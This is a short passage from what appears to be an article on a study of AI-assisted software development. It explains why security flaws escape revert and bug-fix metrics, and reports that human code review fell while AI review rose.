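Security flaws rarely lead to a revert. Version E of the unsubscribe function gives every honest visitor the right result, so nobody has a reason to complain until an attacker deletes someone else's address. By then other code may depend on the function, and the team would probably fix the faulty line rather than revert the whole change. The study's other measure counts bug fixes within 7 or 14 days, which is too short a window for flaws that can stay hidden for months.

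People at the company also had fewer chances to notice a flaw before release. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The study did not measure how many vulnerabilities the AI reviewers caught or missed.
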